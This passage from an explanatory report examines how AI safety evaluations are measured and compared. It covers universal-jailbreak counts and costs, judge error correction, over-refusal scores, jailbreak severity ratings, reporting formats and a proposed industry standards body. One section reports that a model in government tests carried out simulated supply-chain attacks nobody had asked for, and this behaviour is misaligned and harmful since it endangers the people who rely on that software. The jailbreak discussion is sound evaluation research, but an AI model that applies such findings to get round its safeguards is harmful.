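Another approach is to divide the cost of the search by the number of working jailbreaks it finds. The research nonprofit FAR.AI did this with four models, as it explains in the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran a 1,500-attack search against each model and counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons.

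| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Found with 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one | About $58 | About $278 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The gap between the two weaker models depends on the search method. Grok has 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search but only 1.7 times as many in the expert search. Grok's total of 448 also depends on what counts as a distinct jailbreak. FAR.AI combined about 60 published techniques, so a developer that blocked one technique might stop many of the 448 at once. The total could be much smaller under the "independently fixable" test for software flaws.

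The cost for the two stronger models is an uncertain lower limit. If the failed search cost $14,200, finding nothing is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average cost per success of about a third of that, or $4,700. That would still be 17 times the cost for Gemini, so the main finding still holds.

A model with zero universal jailbreaks may still give harmful answers, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests in every domain would not count as universal. The result also applies only to the attacks tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, which a model can meet without being secure.

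### When published rates can be compared

Most published rates come from studies that used different attacks and rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often cannot support claims that one system is safer than another or that one attack is more effective. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for a comparison. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its probability accurately (measurement validity).

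They illustrate the condition of coherence with a medical analogy. It would be a mistake to compare the two-year survival rate under a new drug with the three-year rate under an old one, however many patients took part. They found much the same error in a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The older method got one reply per harmful goal, while the new one generated 392 and submitted the most promising to the judge. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

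Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment. At most settings, the share of single replies that succeeded stayed near 20%, but at some of those settings the share of goals with at least one success in 49 replies rose sharply. Much of the reported advantage therefore came from counting the best of many replies. They also collected 50 replies to each of 160 requests without a jailbreak and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The five-point difference is not exact because the judges were not identical, but a new method ought to do better than repeating requests without a jailbreak before anyone calls it effective.

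A success rate can also mislead when answering some of the test requests wouldn't break the policy. The earlier study had concluded that jailbreaks easily defeated OpenAI's ban on political uses, since they succeeded over 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten political requests and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two would be harmless. If a model answered all ten, the jailbreak success rate would be 100%, even though perhaps only one answer broke the policy.

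One confirmed jailbreak is still enough to prove that a weakness exists, and the researchers exempt testing that looks only for examples. Their criticism applies when someone turns the examples into a rate and ranks systems by it. Correcting the rate afterwards is often impossible because few studies record every attempt.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Most large tests use a model as the judge. Let α be the true violation rate, t the share of violations that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate that the tester can expect to report is

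R = tα + f(1 − α).

With a true violation rate of 2%, a judge that catches 90% of violations and clears 97% of harmless answers gives

R = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.0294 = 4.74%.

The reported violation rate is more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flagged answers are harmless. The judge is right about 97% of the time, but harmless answers are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the violations.

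Rearranging the equation gives R = f + α(t − f), and therefore

α = (R − f)/(t − f).

In the example, (0.0474 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, the true rate. The correction needs accurate values for t and f, and at low violation rates it is very sensitive to f:

| Share of harmless answers wrongly flagged (f) | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% |
| 3% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | Below zero |

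To estimate f to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, people would have to check about 1,100 harmless answers. The correction also becomes unreliable when t is close to f, because the judge then barely distinguishes violations from harmless answers and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

A more serious problem for comparisons is that f and t may differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the tester would report 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Applying the same average correction to both would still leave a false gap between them.

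In one study the researchers cite, judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The researchers recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method, because otherwise a tester cannot tell whether a model is safer or the judge's errors favor it. This requires more checking, since 1,100 answers for each of four models is 4,400 in total.

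Counting the best of many attempts increases false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, a model that never breaks its rules would still appear to fail on 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of goals with 50 attempts each. The real figure would probably be lower, because judges tend to repeat the same mistake on similar answers. The formula for α applies to single answers, so it cannot correct this per-goal rate. The tester has to make the correction at the level of single answers or have people confirm at least one success for each goal. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from repetition alone may also include some of this error.

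### What refusals cost

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Safety tests therefore need a second rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones, because almost any model will answer an obviously harmless question, such as one about cooking.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of just over 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, pairs each of them with a harmless prompt. It ranks models by a risk score and prints the over-refusal score beside it, so readers can decide how much each matters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. If the combination is an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

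score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered).

Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 95% and answers 97%. If w, the weight given to refusing harmful requests, is 80%, Y scores 95.4 and X scores 93.2. If w is 90%, X scores 96.1 and Y scores 95.2. The ranking changes when w is about 87%, and no test result can settle whether w should be above or below that.

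The number of harmful requests in real use also matters. If 100 of 10,000 requests on a sensitive subject are harmful, X would stop 99 of them and wrongly refuse 2,970 harmless ones, while Y would stop 95 and wrongly refuse 297. Whether blocking four more harmful requests justifies about 2,700 more wrong refusals depends on what those four could lead to. Many people would accept the trade to block help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but few would accept it to block help with petty fraud.

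Artificial Analysis limits the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids most disputes like the one over political requests. But the index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, so a model could score well while behaving badly in all three.

### The model or the product?

Developers usually deploy a model with classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, so a test with these classifiers off measures something different from a test with them on.

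According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, and nobody had asked the models to carry them out. Because no attacker was trying to break the models, these figures are rates of unrequested misconduct and don't belong in a table of jailbreak success rates.

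It also says little about how often a customer's copy of Astra would do this. If the classifiers stop a share b of the runs that would otherwise end in an attack, then

product rate = model rate × (1 − b).

A filter that stopped half of them would leave 14.6%, and one that stopped 78% would bring Astra down to Sol's 6.3%. The classifiers might also block the cybersecurity work that leads up to the attack, and the product's rate could then be close to zero even though the model had not changed. The comparison with Sol compares the models only if Sol's classifiers were also off.

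Unlike AISI, a hospital or bank choosing a supplier needs the rate with filters on. If one developer published only its rate without filters and a rival published only its rate with filters, the first would look worse.

Some rankings mix results for models alone with results for models plus safety filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever protection these include, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate a motivated attacker, who could download a model and leave the filters out. But if a closed model scores higher than an open one, readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters. A company that ran the open model behind a good filter might get a very different result.

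MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead compares each system with itself. Its "resilience gap" is the drop from a system's ordinary safety score to its score under jailbreak attack, and all 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The gap isolates the effect of the attacks, but it should not replace the scores. A system that falls from 95 to 80 has a larger gap than one that falls from 60 to 55, even though it is safer both with and without the attacks.

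### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

An attack success rate counts every success equally, although one jailbreak may produce a rude joke and another a working cyberattack. In June 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. The US government had shut it off days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak, which AI Frontiers describes as narrow. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, writes that the scale was meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks of jailbreaks.

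In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

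| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can use it with little effort, and the work runs automatically |
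| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two ratings describe severity and the other two likelihood. The framework adds the scores to get a final grade from low to critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for that grade. In an invented example, totals of 0 to 3 would be low, 4 to 6 medium, 7 to 9 high and 10 to 12 critical, but a gain of 0 would limit the grade to low and a gain of 3 would guarantee at least high.

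| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total | Grade from total | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak P | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | High | Low |
| Jailbreak Q | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Medium | High |

P is famous, flexible and easy to use, but an attacker could do just as much without it. A plain sum would put it ahead of Q, which unlocks abilities that are not available elsewhere. The limit corrects this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays people for reporting flaws in AI models, shows what happens without one. Its score is

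10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.30 × subjects covered + 0.30 × quality of the answers),

with each item as a share between 0 and 1. A jailbreak that affected every vendor and model and covered every subject, but produced worthless answers, would still score 7 out of 10.

A jailbreak with a gain of 0 can still be harmful. The Forum wants developers to handle such jailbreaks under their ordinary policies and security ratings. A count limited to jailbreaks that score above 0 would leave them out.

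### A baseline that moves

Capability gain is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what the attacker could do without it. As other models and tools improve, attackers can do more without the jailbroken model. A jailbreak with a gain of 2 in 2026 might therefore have a gain of 0 in 2028, even if it still works and the model gives the same answers.

This is sensible for a security team deciding what to fix this week, but it makes trends hard to interpret. If a developer's average grade falls over two years, its safeguards may have improved, or a rival may have released an equally capable model with no safeguards. One strong open-weight model could lower the grades of many jailbreaks overnight without anyone fixing them. Recording the date and the baseline tools would let others rescore old jailbreaks. A developer that rescored the same 20 each year could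 then show how much of a fall in its average grade came from changes in the baseline.

The top of the scale moves for a different reason. A gain of 3 refers to the model without its safeguards, so it represents more danger in a stronger model. Two developers could each report one jailbreak with a gain of 3, even though one model can find unknown flaws in major software and the other can do only slightly more than existing tools.

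### What the comparison with CVSS shows

Tom's Hardware calls the framework a rough analogue of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The disputed curl flaw received its 9.8 under this system. CVSS combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage this does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw scores zero if it damages none of these, however easy it is to exploit, so damage limits the score much as capability gain limits the grade in the Forum's framework.

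The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and should stay the same unless someone learns more about the flaw. Separate measures cover changing threats, such as whether attack code is in circulation. The Forum includes the changing baseline in its most important rating, so its grades go out of date sooner than CVSS base scores. Publishing a fixed rating of what the jailbroken model did, alongside the current gain, would bring the framework closer to CVSS and add little work for assessors.

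CVSS also assumes that a flaw behaves much the same each time, but a jailbreak may work once in 50 attempts. None of the Forum's four ratings directly measures reliability. A grade would be more useful if reported with an attack success rate and its unit, because a critical jailbreak that works 1% of the time calls for a different response from one that works every time.

Software security also uses other methods alongside CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two of them: EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC, a decision tree for choosing how urgently to act. EPSS and SSVC separate questions that the Forum's final grade combines. A single grade is quicker to use, but it can be the same for a severe jailbreak that is hard to find and a milder one that is widely known. Publishing all four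 ratings would show the difference.

Business Standard's *Explained* describes the Forum's aim as a common method for measuring severity. The framework can achieve this only if different assessors agree. The terms "little effort" and "a novice" leave room for judgement, and a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to choose the lower number. Before version 2, the Forum's members could test their agreement by independently rating the same set of jailbreaks and publishing how far their ratings differed.

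## Which shared schemes for reporting evaluation results exist?

A scheme for evaluation results can standardise the test, the conditions under which testers run it, or only how they describe it. Most existing schemes standardise only the description. A standard description does not make two scores comparable, but readers can use it to check whether they are.

### What one record contains

Every Eval Ever, from Batzner and colleagues, is a common format for evaluation results and a public database of results in that format. Each record covers one evaluation of one model, and that evaluation may include thousands of individual runs.

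The table fills in a record for Meta's LLaMA 65B, the older model mentioned earlier. It scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The last column contains only the entries a reader could make from the bare scores.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Entry for LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who reported the result, whether they ran the test or copied the score, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an independent party | Not given |
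| Model | The developer, the model's name, and the service or software that ran it | Meta, LLaMA 65B; service or software not given |
| Harness | The name and version of the test software | Not given |
| Settings | Temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), limits on the length of answers, and similar parameters | Not given |
| Result | The benchmark, the metric and its range, whether a higher score is better, the score and its uncertainty | MMLU, accuracy from 0 to 100, higher is better; 63.7 or 48.8; uncertainty not given |
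| Individual outputs (optional) | Every prompt, answer and score, plus tool calls if the model is an agent | Not given |

The missing uncertainty is harmless here. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points, and chance cannot explain a difference of 14.9 points. The missing harness matters more because it prevents comparison with other models. A rival model with a score of 55 and no named harness could be better or worse than LLaMA 65B. With the individual outputs, a reader could check whether the model gave different answers in the two tests or the harnesses graded the same answers differently.

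The database keeps both scores as valid records. Nobody can edit a record after the database accepts it, so errors lead to a visible correction or retraction. Every evaluation gets its own identifier, even if it repeats an earlier evaluation, so counting distinct evaluations requires removing duplicates, as with incident records.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 more commented informally. The format includes a field if an existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to report it in future. It requires an entry for the source, the model, the harness and the results, but contributors can leave out settings they do not know, because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

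By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% came from alphaXiv, a platform built around research papers, which often omit settings. The service that ran the model is recorded for only about 2% of results. Batzner and colleagues also calculate an average that gives each of the 31 source formats equal weight, which raises the figure to 27%.

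### What public results leave out

Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It matches different names for the same model and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For instance, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on a particular set called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Each result also gets four signals that show whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or organisations diverge.

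To decide what a report should contain, the researchers selected 52 papers from 748 candidates and coded 730 recommendations from them. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (the paper's abstract gives ten). They then applied the system to the public results of 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

| Question | What adds one to the count | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone rerun the test? | A combination of model, benchmark and metric | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) lack at least one basic setting |
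| Is the benchmark well documented? | A benchmark | The median has 10.7% of 28 fields, or about three |
| Has more than one party reported a score? | A pair of model and benchmark | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs have only one |
| Do organisations agree? | A group of scores from several organisations on one metric | 94 of 181 (51.9%) diverge by more than a 5% threshold |

The 96.5% figure is mostly due to two missing settings. The limit on answer length is missing from 95.6% of the combinations, and the temperature from 93.9%. Some of these values may be in a paper's appendix but not in the database, so the figure reflects the usable public record better than what testers wrote down. For agents, the record of their plan and its limits was missing in every case.

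For the 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and independent evaluators, developers' results included none of the basic settings, while independent results included 16.6% of them on average.

The finding that organisations disagree about half the time is weaker because it rests on 181 groups, and people may be more likely to retest a model whose score looks doubtful. The five-point threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks, two independent evaluations will differ by more than five percentage points about 60% of the time. On a test with 14,000 questions, the same gap would almost certainly reflect a difference in conditions.

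Despite the similar name, *EvalCards* (November 2025) is a separate proposal. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues reviewed 68 papers and designed a short document that a developer would publish with each model. It lists the languages and input types tested, the capability and safety results with their metrics and prompting methods, and any outside risk assessment. Developers would also name a team to answer challenges to their claims.

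Evaluation Cards identifies gaps across thousands of published results, while EvalCards is meant to keep developers from leaving such gaps when they report results. Developers might have a lot to add. A sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, lists 11 capability results, but six have no metric, and the sections for safety tests and outside assessments are empty.

### Schemes for frontier safety tests

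General formats do little to show whether a test is relevant to a serious danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it to write a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline for later reports but doesn't show whether developers have adopted the checklist.

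Two developers could meet all 28 STREAM criteria while using different questions, harnesses and pass marks. STREAM would make these differences easier to see but would not remove them.

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft does not prescribe a particular benchmark or harness, so testers who follow it can still get scores under different conditions.

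The EU code of practice requires its signatories to send the AI Office a model report when they release a model that falls under the code. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored its evaluations and how it drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers have to test a model hard enough to match what a realistic attacker could get from it, but the code largely leaves the choice of tests to them.

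Only joint testing standardises the test itself. In exercises organised by the international network of AI institutes, several government bodies run the same tests on the same models and compare their results. An exercise in 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The institutes wanted to improve their methods, not to rank developers, so the exercises are better evidence of how much results vary between testers than of which company's models are safer.

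| Scheme | The test | Its conditions | Its description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards | No | No | Yes, with warnings about gaps |
| EvalCards | No | No | Yes, one document per model |
| STREAM | No | No | Yes, for chemical and biological tests |
| NIST draft | No | Recommended practices | Recommended practices |
| EU model reports | No | A minimum standard | Yes, for the AI Office |
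| Joint testing | Yes, within one exercise | Mostly, within one exercise | Yes, within one exercise |

Two developers could therefore comply with the first six schemes and still publish scores that nobody can rank.

### Is a better description enough?

Even a detailed description of an evaluation can fail to explain why two results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with official results from HELM, an evaluation harness from Stanford University. On one benchmark, the two sets of results shared no questions, even though both used the same recipe. A change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the rerun selected different examples. On another, the official records contained empty answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly higher. Comparing individual outputs revealed both problems,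 which an average score would have hidden.

In some cases, though, a good record lets readers convert one score into another. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Its formula is

perplexity = e^(L/N),

where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the number of units in it. Some programs count tokens and others count words:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
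|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

A reader who compared OPT's score per token with Llama's score per word would see a gap of 2.1. The gap is 5.4 if both scores are per token and 3.5 if both are per word. L is the same whichever unit the program uses, so

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens/words).

Llama's two scores imply about 1.28 tokens per word, since 5.47^1.28 is about 8.8. Anyone with the token and word counts can convert one score to the other without running the model again. No formula can convert scores between the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, because the gap between them changed with the model's effort level, so someone has to run the test again.

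Standardising the test creates other problems, because a fixed set of questions can leak into training data and a developer that knows which test counts can prepare for it. A detailed record may speed up the leak, since the file of individual outputs can contain the questions and the correct answers. Batzner and colleagues make this file optional, and their format can also store its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A tester could publish the checksum and show the file only to auditors, who could confirm that the file had not changed since the checksum was published. This protects the questions as long as the auditors keep them secret and the developer does not keep the prompts sent to its model.

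If regulators rewarded developers for filling in 28 documentation fields, some would fill them with true but useless text. Evaluation Cards gives no grades or pass marks, which reduces this incentive but also the pressure to improve.

Developers have good reason to keep some details private, since a biological test may contain questions that would help an attacker, and a description of how a company got the best performance from its model may help a competitor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, but argues that public reports let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Under the EU code, the AI Office similarly receives full reports, and the public receives summaries where needed.

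However, secrecy does not explain the most common omissions. An attacker would learn nothing about weapons from a test's temperature setting or its limit on answer length, and a competitor would learn very little. A developer could publish both settings for every test and still withhold the questions.

There is little evidence that the large developers have adopted these formats. Every Eval Ever lists Google DeepMind as the source of 108 of its results (0.05%) and does not list OpenAI or Anthropic as source organisations. Some of their scores have probably entered the database through research papers, without any effort from the companies. Reuel and colleagues are working on integration with Hugging Face and are in contact with the US and UK institutes. They also acknowledge that earlier documentation forms, which people had to fill in by hand, never became widespread.

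### The proposed industry standards body

A body with authority over several developers could require them all to use the same test. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that he wanted it to test advanced models before release and to have government oversight, industry funding and independent experts on its staff.

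Evidence from the following months indicates that a standards body was planned, but not that it was launched. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Scripps News reports that all three companies either declined to comment to CNN or did not respond. Later that month, The Information cited unnamed sources in reporting a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a starting date of late 2026 or early 2027. SAFA is not the same as SAFE, the exchange for AI findings.

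Accounts of that report differ on how far the plan had advanced. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) says the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), lists him as one of several candidates for senior posts and adds that nobody had formally approached some of the candidates. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also describes a plan.

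According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, define how companies should meet their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If SAFA ran one test under one set of conditions, it could publish scores that readers could rank. If it only accredited auditors, it would also need to fix the test conditions, because two approved auditors could otherwise use different harnesses and get different scores for the same model.

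SAFA's membership would also limit any ranking. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

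Smaller companies fear that the largest ones would write rules to suit themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel". Competition law is another obstacle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption so that laboratories can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, as "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Hassabis's original design partly addresses the fear of a cartel because it included government oversight and seats for open-source representatives. The version ETV Bharat describes does less to address it because it would operate independently of government. Senator Bernie Sanders objects to voluntary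 industry standards altogether and wants binding international rules.

Two other agreements mention standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to develop and follow common technical standards and to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Google and Meta did sign the separate White House accord, along with SpaceX, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither commitment requires them to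 use the same tests.
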